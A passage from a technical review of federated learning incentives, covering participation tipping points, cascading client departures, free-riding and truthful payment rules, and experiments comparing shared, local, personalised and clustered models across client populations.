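| 5 | 2.4 | 8 |
| 8 | 2.63 | 8 |
| 10 | 2.7 | 8 |

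If the hospitals expect four participants, five join. That raises the expectation to five, and then eight join and stay. If they expect three, only two join, and then none do. The tipping point lies between three and four. Both zero and eight are stable equilibria, and the federation's starting point determines which one it reaches.

Hu and colleagues use this to keep payments low. The coordinator pays the clients with the lowest costs, and only as many as it needs to pass the next tipping point. Here it would cover the costs of four hospitals, 7.6 in total, and the other four would then join unpaid. Paying all eight would cost 16.6. If a federation stops at a smaller equilibrium, the coordinator repeats the procedure until the federation reaches the largest one. When clients have different amounts of data, the coordinator must choose the cheapest set that brings in enough samples, which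 is a version of the knapsack problem.

The savings depend on the clients' costs. If each client's cost equals the gain at the point where it would join, the coordinator has to pay everyone. The last two hospitals in the example would not join even if all the others did, and the coordinator doesn't try to recruit them. In a small federation, the coordinator may not need to pay anyone. It could ask four hospitals to sign an agreement that takes effect only if all four sign, since each would then gain more than its cost.

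### Chains of departures

A federation that has passed its tipping point can fall back below it. Suppose eight hospitals take part in the example and four withdraw for an outside reason such as a budget freeze. The remaining four still gain 2.25 each, so others return and the federation recovers. If five withdraw, the remaining three gain only 2 each, so one or more of them leave, and then the rest do.

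Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning*, call this a domino exit. In their model, F(x) is the share of clients that will take part in the next round if a share x takes part now. A tipping point is a share where F(x) = x, but from which any small disturbance moves participation further away. Below it, participation falls to a lower stable level.

Domino exits are impossible if F is a contraction, which means that a drop in participation always causes a smaller drop in the next round. For example, a 10-point drop might cause a further drop of 6 points, then a smaller one. Participation then settles at a single stable level from any starting point. A coordinator could try to make F a contraction by making rewards and penalties less sensitive to short-term changes in participation. Kim and colleagues also propose that the coordinator switch to more cautious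 rules when participation approaches the tipping point, and switch back only after it has recovered. They prove that this prevents a collapse if F is a contraction under the cautious rules, with a stable level no lower than the tipping point.

This condition is hard to meet, because the coordinator must know roughly where the tipping point is and have rules that would work from any starting point. The rules can also discourage clients from taking part. Kim and colleagues simulated a federation that rewards clients for test scores, in which 30% of the clients try to raise their scores without improving the model. When the coordinator relied less on public tests, which are easier to manipulate, participation fell from 67% to 60%.

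Privacy costs can also lead clients to leave during training. In simulations in *Strategic Incentivization for Locally Differentially Private Federated Learning* (2025), clients added noise to their updates to protect their data. Without sufficient incentives, three clients dropped out after round 10, and ten clients also dropped out partway. Under a scheme that excludes clients whose updates are too noisy, all of them chose the highest noise level the coordinator accepted and stayed to the end.

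Kim and colleagues' function depends only on how many clients take part, not on which ones. This suits a federation in which each departure makes the model worse for everyone who stays. When clients' data differ, a departure may help the others. If C leaves the plain federation of three hospitals, the error of A and B falls from 1.55 to 1.5, so no chain of departures follows.

### Clients that use the model but contribute little

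In the network effects game, only participants get the shared model. If clients can use the model without supplying much data, the difficulty is getting them to contribute. *Incentives in Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Agents* (Procaccia, Shao and Shapira) studies clients that each want at least a certain probability of an error below some target on their own data. Each client chooses how many samples to label, pays for each one, and would prefer to rely on samples that others label.

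There may be no stable set of contributions. In their example, there are three kinds of cases, and each client mostly sees one kind and occasionally another. With simplified numbers, client 1 reaches its target if either it or client 2 contributes a sample. Similarly, client 2 can rely on client 3, and client 3 on client 1. Each client therefore contributes exactly when the one it relies on does not. If client 1 contributes, client 3 doesn't need to, so client 2 has to, and then client 1 can stop. If client 1 doesn't contribute, client 3 has to, so client 2 doesn't need to, and then client 1 has to start. An equilibrium exists only if clients can choose their contributions at random.

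Stable contributions can also be very wasteful. Suppose Alice and Bob each see the other's typical case only 2% of the time. One sample from each covers both cases with 96% probability. But if Bob contributes nothing, Alice needs about 160 samples to reach the same probability. Bob then has no reason to start contributing and Alice can't stop, so this is an equilibrium.

Alice and Bob also have a good equilibrium, in which each contributes one sample. Procaccia and colleagues construct other cases in which even the best equilibrium is wasteful. Bob's data include a rare case that would answer most of Alice's questions, but Bob meets his own target without any data, so he contributes nothing in any equilibrium. The price of stability has no upper limit in these cases, but it grows slowly as the error target shrinks. Ignoring constant factors, it is 1 + log(1/ε)/log(1/δ), where ε is the error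 target and δ the accepted probability of missing it. For a 1% error target and a 5% chance of missing it, that is about 2.5. With the same 5% chance, it reaches 10 only for error targets of around one in a trillion. Moderate waste therefore seems a more realistic concern than extreme waste.

Maleki, Raghavan and Yousefian (2026), in *Incentive-Aware Federated Averaging with Performance Guarantees under Strategic Participation*, show how clients could reach an equilibrium without payments. In each training round, every client sends its model and the number of samples it plans to use, and adjusts that number to reduce its cost minus its benefit. If the costs and benefits satisfy certain conditions, the contributions converge to an equilibrium, and when there are several, a variant of the method finds the one with the highest welfare. Neither version can remove the waste that remains in the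 best equilibrium. The method also requires a minimum contribution from every client, so it covers how much clients contribute but not whether they join.

### Paying clients what they contribute

Procaccia and colleagues instead let a coordinator assign the contributions. Finding the assignment that needs the fewest samples is computationally intractable in general, but a linear program gives a reasonable approximation. On handwriting data with a small set of candidate models, the program's assignments used between 1.7 and 4.2 times as many samples as the minimum.

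The coordinator needs to know what each client's data look like, and a client might misreport this to get a smaller assignment. Their solution is to pay each client exactly its cost, plus or minus a fixed amount:

payment to client i = cᵢ × mᵢ + Cᵢ

Here cᵢ is the cost per sample, mᵢ the number of samples assigned, and Cᵢ a constant that doesn't depend on the client's report. A client that reports honestly reaches its accuracy target and bears no cost beyond the constant. A client that misreports can't do better, and might miss its target. For two clients, Procaccia and colleagues show that when the coordinator uses an approximate assignment, this is essentially the only rule of its kind that gives clients no reason to misreport, so it would be difficult to replace with a cheaper one.

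Someone has to fund the payments. The coordinator can recover some of the money by making Cᵢ negative, which amounts to a membership fee. For example, Alice and Bob could each pay a fee equal to the cost of one sample and get it back for contributing that sample. But the coordinator has to set the fees without using the clients' own reports, so it can't generally match them to the contributions. Procaccia and colleagues conclude that some outside funding or cost sharing is unavoidable. The rule also assumes that the coordinator knows the cost per sample and can verify that clients deliver what it assigns.

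Other clients' data never hurt in this game either. Procaccia and colleagues found that more data lowered the error at any fixed mix of two people's handwriting samples. A test that added only the other writer's samples would give stronger evidence, because that is where bias would appear.

### Refusals caused by bias and refusals caused by cost

A client that stays out of the federation is deterred by bias if it would refuse to join even for free, and by cost otherwise. The coordinator has to find out which applies, because a remedy for one can fail or backfire for the other.

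A one-off payment could get ten hospitals with 25 records each to join a plain shared model, as in the network effects game. But each would then have an error of 0.94 instead of 0.4, and would leave once the payment ended. There is no tipping point beyond which they would stay, because every additional member makes the model worse for the others.

Clustering can be just as unhelpful when the obstacle is cost. In the example with eight participating hospitals, all of them want the same model. If the coordinator took the two absent hospitals as a sign of bias and split the eight into two groups of four, the gain from taking part would fall from 2.63 to 2.25. The three hospitals with costs of 2.3 would leave, and unless all three were in the same group, both groups would fall below the tipping point and dissolve.

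Personalised models remove bias as a reason for refusing to join, at least on average and in the simple settings where the formulas hold. Any remaining refusals are due to cost and are most likely among large clients. In the example with 30, 30, 30 and 300 records, joining is worth about seven extra records to the large hospital, and its presence is worth about one extra record to each small hospital. The small hospitals could share some of that benefit with it, along the lines of Hasan's payments between pairs of clients. But if joining costs the large hospital more than collecting about ten records would, the cost exceeds what all four hospitals together gain from its membership, and only outside money would bring it in.

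## Experiments comparing shared and local models client by client

For neural networks, finding out which clients have a reason to stay out requires measuring errors on actual data. Most experiments in federated learning report the shared model's accuracy averaged over all clients or on a pooled test set, which doesn't show which clients would do better with a local model. In the three-hospital example, training together lowers the total error from 30 to 25.7, yet hospital C would do better alone.

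### What a comparison has to fix

To test whether a particular client gains from the shared model, researchers have to compare it with that client's own local model. The result depends heavily on how they set up the comparison.

Experimenters have to decide how long to train each client's local model and how carefully to tune it. A local model that is untuned or trained for only a few steps is easy for the shared model to beat, which makes clients' reasons to refuse the shared model look rarer than they are.

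Researchers comparing shared and local models also have to choose test data. A hospital cares about accuracy for its own future patients, not for the average patient. *A Survey on Federated Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (2025) cites a result in which locally fine-tuned models did up to 7% worse than federated ones on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. This is evidence that federation preserves broad knowledge, but a client that wants to summarise its own documents can't decide from it whether to join.

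A client may use the shared model unchanged or train it further on its own data. The theory suggests that this choice matters a lot because mixing the shared model with a local one makes joining worthwhile on average for every client.

### Next-word prediction for 80,000 Reddit users

*Salvaging Federated Learning by Local Adaptation* (Yu, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2020) is an early large-scale comparison. Its clients were 80,000 Reddit users, each with between 150 and 500 posts from November 2017. The task was to predict the next word, as a phone keyboard does. The shared model had 10 million parameters and trained for 5,000 rounds with 100 users per round. Each user's local model trained from scratch for 100 passes over that user's posts. Yu and colleagues tested both models on the most recent tenth of each user's posts.

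Yu and colleagues repeated the comparison with CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of object, which they split among 100 clients with different mixes of objects. The clients had no test photographs of their own, so the researchers measured each model's accuracy for every kind of object on a common test set and weighted the results by the client's own mix.

They also trained shared models with two common protections. Differential privacy limits what a model can reveal about any one user. To apply it, the coordinator capped the size of each user's update and added random noise to the average. Median aggregation protects against malicious clients by taking the median of the updates for each parameter instead of their average. The table gives the clients for whom the shared model was less accurate than their local one, before and after they adapted the shared model to their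 own data.

| How the coordinator combined updates | Reddit users worse off | After adaptation | Image clients worse off (of 100) | After adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 9.22% | 0.04% | 1 | 0 |
| Differential privacy | 21.16% | 1.85% | 11 | 0 |
| Median | 52.15% | 18.72% | 34 | 0 |

Average accuracy can hide much of the protections' effect on individual users. Median aggregation lowered average accuracy on the Reddit task by only 2.81 percentage points, but it raised the share of users whose local model outperformed the shared one from about a tenth to more than half. The protections limit the influence of unusual updates, so they reduce accuracy most for users whose writing the shared model already fits badly.

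The 7,377 Reddit users who were worse off under plain averaging tended to write little and use simple words, but their posts were unlike anyone else's. One, for example, repeats the phrase "gucci gang". A small model trained on such posts predicts them very well. This pattern differs from Donahue and Kleinberg's prediction that the clients with the most data leave first. It is closer to Yi and colleagues' game, in which clients stay out because their data are far from the group's. All the Reddit users had between 150 and 500 posts, so the experiment was not a strong test of the effect of the amount of data.

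The exact shares are uncertain because each user's test set contains only about 15 to 50 posts. With a different month of posts, the other model would presumably have done better for some users. Yu and colleagues tried five learning rates for the shared model and three for adapting it, but describe no such search for the local models. Better-tuned local models might have beaten the shared one for more users.

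### What adaptation changed

Yu and colleagues tested four ways for a client to adapt the finished shared model without help from the coordinator:

- Fine-tuning continues training all the parameters on the client's own data.
- A variant freezes everything except the top layer and trains only that.
- Multi-task learning continues training but penalises changes to the parameters that matter most for the other clients' data.
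- Knowledge distillation continues training while keeping the model's outputs close to those of the shared model.

Adaptation raised average accuracy on the Reddit task by 2.32 points under plain averaging, and left only 28 of 79,097 users with a local model that beat the adapted one. Yu and colleagues excluded about 900 users with very small vocabularies or mostly symbols. Users with poor local models gained the most, although they already had a reason to join. Users with good local models gained less, but usually enough for the adapted model to beat their local one.

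The theory of mixing predicts this result for the average client, and here it also held for almost every individual client. But the figures appear to use whichever technique worked best for each user, which would overstate the benefit of adaptation if that choice relied on the test posts. Adaptation also helped much less when the shared model used the median. Yu and colleagues suspect that the median excludes some users from the shared model entirely, which leaves them with a poor starting point.

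A client can adapt a shared model whether or not it helped to train it. Yu and colleagues retrained the model without the 7,377 users who had no reason to join. Average accuracy fell from 20.021% to 20.008%, and accuracy on the excluded users' own posts fell from 20.301% to 20.076%. An excluded user who could still download the model would therefore lose about a fifth of a percentage point by not contributing. Adaptation gives these users a reason to want the model but hardly any reason to contribute data, unless the coordinator restricts the model to participants.

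The same retraining also suggests that these users' departure would not set off further departures, since the remaining 72,623 users lost almost nothing.

### Training for the number of satisfied clients

Cho, Jhunjhunwala and colleagues (2022), in *Maximizing Global Model Appeal in Federated Learning*, make the share of satisfied clients the goal of training. Each client k sets a requirement ρₖ, which is the loss it needs the shared model to beat. The shared model w appeals to the client if its loss on the client's data, fₖ(w), is below that requirement, and

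global model appeal = number of clients with fₖ(w) < ρₖ ÷ number of all clients

If each client's requirement is the loss of its local model, appeal is the share of clients who would choose the shared model over their own. By this measure, the plain shared model for Reddit users had an appeal of roughly 91%.

Training can't maximise this share directly. A client switches abruptly from dissatisfied to satisfied, so a small change in the model usually has no effect on the count and gives no indication of which way to adjust the parameters. Cho and colleagues' method, MaxFL, replaces the abrupt switch with a smooth S-shaped curve. Each client's update then receives the weight

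weight = s × (1 − s), where s = 1/(1 + e^(−gap)) and gap = the shared model's loss − ρₖ

The weight is highest, at 0.25, when the shared model exactly matches the client's requirement, and falls to 0.045 when the gap is 3 in either direction. Suppose one client is satisfied by a margin of 3, another misses its requirement by 0.5, and a third misses by 3. Ignoring a small constant in the update rule, the client that narrowly misses gets 72% of the total weight and the others get 14% each. The method therefore gives most of the weight to clients it can still win over and little to those far from satisfied.

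Fairness methods do the opposite and give more weight to the clients that the model serves worst. Cho and colleagues found that one of them, q-FFL, had an appeal of at most 3% on photographs of clothing and 9% on tweets, compared with 55% and 41% for MaxFL. A slight improvement for the worst-served clients doesn't satisfy them, and it can make the model unsatisfactory for others. Keeping as many members as possible in a federation may therefore require neglecting the most atypical ones.

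### Simulations in which dissatisfied clients leave

Cho and colleagues also ran training in which clients took part for the first 10 of 200 rounds, then could opt out or back in depending on whether the shared model met each client's requirement. One task used photographs of clothing (FMNIST) spread over 100 clients, and the other used handwritten characters (EMNIST) spread over 500. Cho and colleagues also tested the final model on new clients that had not taken part in training.

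| Task and method | Accuracy, training clients | Appeal, training clients | Accuracy, new clients | Appeal, new clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing, federated averaging | 43.7% | 4% | 43.1% | 7% |
| Clothing, MaxFL | 70.9% | 37% | 74.5% | 39% |
| Characters, federated averaging | 35.2% | 2% | 37.1% | 6% |
| Characters, MaxFL | 57.3% | 25% | 55.6% | 31% |

Federated averaging satisfied almost no clients, so it continued training with very few. MaxFL kept many more clients and reached a much higher accuracy, although most clients still preferred their own model. Cho and colleagues attribute the higher accuracy to the larger pool of clients. Their tables don't include runs on the same data in which every client had to stay, so it's hard to tell how much of federated averaging's low accuracy came from clients leaving rather than from the data.

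Cho and colleagues used difficult data. They gave clients different mixes of classes and also flipped the labels of 30% of the clients. The same picture could then have different correct answers for different clients, so no single model could satisfy them all. Real clients sometimes disagree like this, but the researchers chose the 30% rate themselves.

The requirement was fairly easy to meet, because each client set it by training a local model for only 100 steps, while the shared model trained for 200 rounds of 10 to 50 steps at each selected client. If the requirement was too easy, the appeal figures are too high, which makes federated averaging's 2% to 4% more striking and MaxFL's 25% to 37% less reassuring. However, the requirement is the local model's loss on its own training data, which is usually lower than its loss on new data, and this makes the requirement harder to meet.

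Cho and colleagues found that appeal stayed at 1% for federated averaging and 55% for MaxFL whether clients trained for 50, 100 or 150 local steps. But they tested this on an easy version of the clothing task, in which each client had only two of the ten kinds of clothing. After 50 steps, clients using whichever model they preferred already reached about 98.6% accuracy, so longer training had little room to raise the accuracy a shared model had to beat. The result may not hold for handwritten characters with 62 classes.

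On the easy version of the task, MaxFL raised appeal among new clients from 8% to 55%, but average accuracy rose only from 98.53% to 98.83% when each client used whichever model it preferred. A client that gains a hundredth of a point counts the same toward appeal as one that gains ten, so appeal indicates how many clients a coordinator can keep, but not how much they benefit.

Fine-tuning narrowed the gap between the methods here too. On the same clothing data, five steps of local training raised federated averaging's appeal for new clients from 8% to 39%, but raised MaxFL's only from 55% to 56%. Local fine-tuning can apparently achieve much of what MaxFL does by reweighting clients.

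In *Federated Learning by Utility-Constrained Stochastic Aggregation for Improving Rational Participation* (2026), Yashwanth, Singh and colleagues let simulated clients leave even sooner. In every round, a client compares the shared model with its own current model on held-out data, and takes part only if the shared model is more accurate. Under this rule, participation in federated averaging collapsed. In the splits with more uneven data, only 11.3% of clients took part on CIFAR-10, 5.4% on the clothing photographs and 1.6% on CIFAR-100, a harder set of photographs with 100 classes.

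The collapse begins in the first rounds. The first shared model averages models that clients trained separately on very different data, so it is worse than most of them. Clients reject it, the coordinator receives fewer updates, and the next shared model is worse still. In Yashwanth and colleagues' own method, FedUCA, each client reports how its accuracy would change with its weight in the average and what accuracy it would accept. The coordinator then looks for weights that satisfy as many clients as possible. Participation stayed between 51% and 54% on all three datasets, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 16.6% to 66.9%. The method relies on honest reports, but a client could demand more accuracy than it needs in order to get more weight.

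Much of the collapse may come from clients judging an unfinished model. When Yashwanth and colleagues made all clients take part for the first five rounds, federated averaging's accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 16.6% to 47.7%. On the more even split of CIFAR-100, it rose from 3.6% to 48.9%, almost as high as FedUCA's 50.2%. They object that forced participation requires payment or authority. But a few dozen organisations that already need a contract to work together could naturally use it to require several rounds before anyone may withdraw. Real organisations would also be more likely to judge the finished model than each intermediate one.

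None of these experiments involves real clients refusing to take part. Yu and colleagues calculated which Reddit users would have had a reason to stay out, but those users didn't know about the federation. In the simulations of Cho and Yashwanth, a rule written by the researchers removes clients as soon as one number is higher than another. The results identify clients with a reason to refuse on accuracy alone, and show what would happen to the model if they all did. They can't show whether an organisation would notice a one-point difference or leave over it.

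### Recent comparisons with tuned local models

Elhussein, Pollet and Gürsoy (2025), in *PLayer-FL*, make the comparison fairer to local training. They study federations of a few clients that each have enough data to train a reasonable model alone, and they choose a learning rate separately for local training and for each federated method. Their own method averages only the early layers of a network, which tend to learn features useful to everyone, while each client keeps its own later layers. It chooses where to split the network after one pass over the data, by measuring how sensitive each layer is to changes in its parameters.

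The table gives F1 scores averaged over classes, with rare classes counting as much as common ones. F1 combines the share of a class's cases that a model finds with how often the model is right when it predicts that class. The last column gives the share of clients whose PLayer-FL model beat both their local model and the plain shared one.

| Data | Local | Federated averaging | PLayer-FL | Clients for whom PLayer-FL beat both |
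|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing photographs | 75.9 | 75.6 | 79.3 | 100% |
| Handwritten characters | 56.9 | 64.2 | 62.2 | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 61.6 | 65.4 | 67.1 | 100% |
| Skin lesions, by hospital | 53.1 | 43.3 | 52.1 | 0% |
| Heart disease, by hospital | 42.0 | 40.4 | 41.9 | 25% |
| Sentiment of tweets, by user | 57.4 | 52.6 | 59.6 | 20% |
| Deaths in hospital, by diagnosis | 58.6 | 63.0 | 63.0 | 50% |

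Local training did better than federated averaging on four of the seven datasets, though the difference for clothing was well within the margin of error. The largest gap was for skin lesions, where the shared model scored almost ten points lower.

The results depend on the measure. On plain accuracy, local training was ahead on only two datasets, skin lesions and tweets, and no gap in either direction exceeded 2.5 points. The shared model is therefore worse mainly at recognising rare classes. This would matter to a hospital that needs to detect a rare cancer, but might not to one that mostly sees common conditions.

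The test in the last column is stricter than asking whether a client benefits from joining. It counts a client as a failure if its personalised model beats its local model but only matches the plain shared model, although that client has a good reason to take part. This probably explains the 0% for handwritten characters, where the plain shared model did best on average, but not the 0% for skin lesions, where local training had the highest average.

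Elhussein and colleagues also tested Yu and colleagues' remedy of fine-tuning the finished shared model. On four of the seven datasets, no client did better with the fine-tuned model than with both the shared and local models. For skin lesions, the fine-tuned model scored 43.5 on average, hardly better than the shared model and far below the local one. Fine-tuning thus worked for almost every Reddit user but failed for clients that had enough data of their own. A model trained only on one Reddit user's few hundred posts can't learn much English, so a shared model gives that user a lot for fine-tuning to build on. Clients with enough data depend less on others for the basics.

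### Fine-tuned language models

Organisations that want a language model today usually fine-tune a strong pretrained one instead of training from scratch. They often do this by training a small set of additional parameters, called an adapter, while the rest of the model stays fixed. In federated fine-tuning, clients exchange only their adapters.

Pretraining improves the local option because a client needs its own data only to adapt the model to its task, not to train it on language from scratch. In the linear-regression version of the theory, the variance of a local model grows with the number of parameters the client has to estimate. If something similar holds here, a client with a pretrained model needs less data to do better alone. Other clients' data still bias the shared model, and this bias may be larger when clients want the model for entirely different tasks.

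*FedALT* (2025) reports that when clients with different tasks shared one adapter, some did worse than with an adapter they had trained alone. Replacing the shared adapter with several smaller ones didn't help.

Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FLAME*, compared shared and local adapters using 12 clients, three on each of four tasks. All clients fine-tuned a small version of Meta's Llama model, and the local adapters had the same training budget as the federated ones. Average accuracy was 78.45% for local adapters and 73.58% for a plain shared adapter. Other ways of building a single shared adapter also did worse than local training, by up to 17.23 points.

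Personalised methods did slightly better. The method from *FedALT*, in which each client combines its own adapter with an average of everyone else's, reached 79.06%. Two other personalised methods reached 78.72% and 79.00%. These scores are less than a point above local training, and they varied by one to two points between runs. Xiang and colleagues' own method, which combines a client's adapter with averages from similar and dissimilar groups of clients, reached 80.86%. This is a clearer gain of 2.4 points over local training, but it may not be enough for a client with substantial joining costs. The figures are averages over clients, so some clients may have gained nothing.

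How much federation helps also depends on how long clients train. *Pub2FedIE* (2026) tests language models that extract information from clinical notes, using adapters already trained on public biomedical data. With 30 training steps per client, a shared adapter scored 3.56 F1 points higher than local adapters for Qwen3.5 and 4.06 points higher for Llama3.1. With 120 steps, it scored only 0.18 points higher for Qwen3.5 and 0.67 points lower for Llama3.1. A comparison that stopped at 30 steps would therefore make joining look clearly worthwhile, even though the average client would be indifferent at 120 steps.

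Here too, results varied widely between sources, which the averages did not show. At 60 steps, the shared Llama adapter scored 10.96 points higher than the local one on notes from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records, but 1.45 points lower on notes from UT Physicians, a medical practice. Preparing the adapters on public data helped more than federation did, raising the local models' scores by more than 13 points at 30 steps. A client that can download a well-prepared adapter already has much of the benefit it might have sought from a federation.

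### Do the early shares still hold?

The 9.22% figure applies only to a small network trained from scratch and to users with a few hundred posts each. None of these 2025 and 2026 studies repeats the Reddit experiment with a pretrained model, so the share of keyboard users whose local model would beat the shared one today is unknown. For organisations with a reasonable amount of data, the recent results favour a plain shared model less than Yu and colleagues' did. Local training often matches or beats it on average, which suggests that well over a tenth of such clients would have reason to refuse it.

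Yu and colleagues' more optimistic finding, that adaptation gives almost every client a reason to join, has held up only in part. The best personalised methods usually match or slightly beat local training on average, but the gains are small when clients start from a strong model, and on some datasets no client gains at all. Even a small drawback to joining could keep these clients out.

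## Experiments on clustering clients and testing whether the clusters hold

If one shared model suits only some clients, a coordinator can use clustered federated learning, which trains a separate model for each group of similar clients. An algorithm assigns clients to groups, usually by comparing their losses or model updates. Clients in the same cluster resemble each other statistically, but some might still do better alone or with other partners. Most clustering experiments don't check whether this is the case.

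### IFCA: clients choose among several models

Ghosh, Yin and colleagues (2020), in *An Efficient Framework for Clustered Federated Learning*, introduced the Iterative Federated Clustering Algorithm (IFCA), which later work often uses as a baseline. The coordinator fixes the number of clusters, k, and creates k models with different starting parameters. Each round has four steps:

1. The coordinator sends all k models to the clients taking part in the round.
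2. Each client measures the loss of every model on its own data and picks the model with the lowest loss.
3. The client trains that model further and returns it, along with its choice.
4. The coordinator averages the returned models separately for each cluster.

Clients can switch clusters in any round, and nobody needs to know beforehand which clients are alike.

Suppose hospitals A, B and C have 5 records each, with average recovery times of 9, 10 and 13 days. The coordinator starts with one model that predicts 10 days and another that predicts 12. A and B pick the first model and C picks the second. After training, the models predict 9.5 and 13 days. Every hospital makes the same choice in the next round, so the clusters have settled.

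Settled clusters are stable in a limited sense, because no client would have a lower loss on its own data with another cluster's current model. However, a client can't choose to train alone, and it judges the models on the same records it trains on. This can mislead a client with few records. With the usual parameters, 5 records are too few to show reliably that a hospital is unusual, so C's 13 days are probably due in part to chance. If the noise and the true averages both follow bell curves, the hospitals' expected errors are:

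| Hospital | Average in its records | Expected error with IFCA's clusters | Expected error with one model for all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 1.48 | 1.42 |
| B | 10 | 2.00 | 1.16 |
| C | 13 | 3.53 | 1.72 |

All three hospitals would do better with a single model, but IFCA separates them because the two clusters fit their records better.

Ghosh and colleagues avoid part of this problem in their proofs by having clients use fresh samples to choose a cluster and to train. They prove that IFCA then finds models close to the best possible if clients in the same cluster have exactly the same distribution, each client has enough samples, and the starting models are good. In the linear case, the distance from each starting model to its cluster's ideal model must be at most a quarter of the smallest distance between any two clusters' ideal models. In their experiments, they reuse the same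 data and start from random models, in some cases restarting several times.

One experiment used handwritten digits rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. Another used CIFAR-10 photographs, half of them upside down. Each client's images all had the same rotation. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

| Data | Clients | Images per client | IFCA | One shared model | Local models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
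| Digits | 4,800 | 50 | 94.20 | 86.74 | 63.32 |
| Digits | 2,400 | 100 | 95.05 | 88.65 | 73.66 |
| Digits | 1,200 | 200 | 95.25 | 89.73 | 80.05 |
| Photographs | 200 | 500 | 81.51 | 77.87 | 33.97 |

IFCA beats the shared model by 4 to 7 points. Its lead over local models is much larger, but on the digits it falls from 31 to 15 points as the number of images per client rises from 50 to 200. Even the shared model is far better than a local one here, so these clients would have joined without clustering. The experiment provides little evidence about organisations that have enough data to train a good model alone.

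The data also suit the method, because Ghosh and colleagues used rotation to create clear clusters. They caution that FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters sorted by writer, may not have clear clusters. *Three Approaches for Personalization with Applications to Federated Learning* had found that several other methods did better on FEMNIST than one similar to IFCA.

The coordinator must also guess the number of clusters. *Your Data, My Model* (2024) compared IFCA with a method that doesn't need this number. The two performed similarly on simulated data with two clusters when IFCA was given the correct number. When the data had five clusters and IFCA had only two models, its error was much higher.

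### Splitting a group whose updates conflict

Sattler, Müller and Samek (2019), in *Clustered Federated Learning*, start with one shared model and divide the clients only if that model can't suit all of them:

1. All clients train a shared model by federated averaging until it stops improving.
2. The coordinator checks whether any client's own update is still large. If none is, the model suits everyone and the process ends.
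3. Otherwise, the coordinator calculates the cosine similarity of every pair of updates, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions.
4. It divides the clients into two groups, making the highest similarity between any two clients in different groups as low as possible.
5. Each group continues training separately, and the coordinator repeats the check within it.

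The coordinator can also reject a split if the two groups' updates differ by no more than noise.

When the shared model has stopped changing, the clients' updates cancel out on average, so any updates that are still large must offset one another. In the earlier example with 5, 5 and 25 records and averages of 9, 10 and 13 days, the shared estimate is 12 days. A would lower it by 3 days, B would lower it by 2, and C would raise it by 1. Weighted by records, these changes sum to zero. A's and B's updates have a similarity of 1 with each other and −1 with C's, so the method separates C from A and B.

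The result matches the stable partition in the theory, but for a different reason. C leaves the coalition in Donahue and Kleinberg's game because it has many records, whereas here the method separates it because its average is high. If the method then checked A and B, it would find that they also pull their shared estimate of 9.5 days in opposite directions, by half a day each. Only the threshold for a large update prevents another split, and if it is too low, every client ends up alone.

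The check in step 2 is useful because clients with different data may still be able to share a model. Sattler and colleagues trained a model with two clients, one holding the digits 0 to 4 and the other 5 to 9. Both clients' updates shrank towards zero, so the method would keep them together. When the clients instead labelled the same digits differently, their updates stayed large. So two hospitals with different mixes of patients may not need separate models if similar patients recover equally fast at both.

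In a test with CIFAR-10, Sattler and colleagues divided 20 clients into four groups and shuffled the image labels differently for each group. The shared model's accuracy stalled at about 20%. After the method split the clients in rounds 50, 100 and 150, accuracy rose to almost 60%. This is close to a best case for clustering, because no single model can be right for groups that label the same images differently. In a more realistic test, each of 20 clients held news articles on one of four topics and trained a model to predict the next word. Perplexity, which is lower for better predictions, fell from 42 with one shared model to below 36 with four clusters.

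Sattler and colleagues don't compare their clusters with local models in either test. They point out that the coordinator can always return to the shared model if a split makes performance worse, so clustering should never do worse than ordinary federated learning. But a client whose local model beats both the shared model and its cluster's model would still have a reason to leave.

### How much clustering gains on recent benchmarks

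The benefit of clustering depends on how the clients differ, and IFCA and Sattler's method can perform differently on the same data. *FLUX* (2025) compared them on CIFAR-10 with clients that differed in the images themselves. At the highest of eight levels of difference, accuracy was 19.9% for federated averaging, 20.3% for Sattler's method and 26.5% for IFCA. Another clustering method, FeSEM, reached 28.8%. Sattler's method may have gained so little because the clients' updates didn't clearly conflict.

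*Distilling A Universal Expert from Clustered Federated Learning* (2025) compared clustering with a single shared model while varying how unevenly classes were distributed across clients. The shared model was more accurate when the clients had the same mix of classes and when the mixes were quite uneven. Clustering was more accurate only when they were extremely uneven. A cluster has less data than the whole federation, so its model has to fit its members considerably better to compensate.

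Isaksson, Cöster and colleagues (2026) report some of the most recent gains in *Communication-Efficient Clustered Federated Learning in Non-IID Wireless Networks*. Clients first send the coordinator a compact summary of the main patterns in their data, and the coordinator uses these summaries to form initial clusters. Training then refines the clusters. In one variant, a client picks a model at random but is more likely to pick one with a lower loss. In another, a small network on the client picks a single cluster model to download, whereas IFCA sends every model to every participant.

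| Data | Clients | IFCA | Best new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated radio signals, to choose an antenna beam | 12 base stations | 62.9% | 67.7% |
| Handwritten characters (FEMNIST) | 191 writers | 66.0% | 76.6% |
| Photographs, half of them upside down | 200 | 69.5% | 68.7% |

On the photographs, which have clear clusters, no method was significantly more accurate than IFCA. The method in the table matched it while downloading 45.5% less data. The large gain on the handwritten characters came with 83.1% less downloaded data. But randomly assigning writers to clusters also did reasonably well there, so finding the right partners may not explain the whole improvement.

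Grouping clients by their inputs has a weakness on the radio data, where the same signal may call for different beams at different base stations. When Isaksson and colleagues clustered clients using only the summaries of their input data, accuracy was 0.9 points lower than with one shared model, a difference within the margin of error. IFCA and its variants did better because a client can tell from a model's loss whether the model's answers are right.

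All these figures are averages over clients, so they don't show whether any client would rather train alone or with a partner from another cluster.

### Payments that make a grouping stable

Hasan (2026) studies clusters as coalitions that clients can leave, and adds payments to hold them together. Hasan's 2021 version already gave each pair of clients a mutual gain, but assumed that merging two groups always lowers the loss. It contained no experiments, and it combined all the groups into one model, so the grouping had no effect on what clients received. In the 2026 paper, each coalition trains its own model, and a merger can make the result worse.

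The coordinator in this setting runs the models and earns money from them. A coalition's surplus is the benefit of its model minus the coordinator's costs and the members' costs. The coordinator sets a value vᵢⱼ for each pair of clients, which can be negative if the two don't fit together. After its own costs, a client receives

payoff of client i = the sum of vᵢⱼ over all other members j of its coalition

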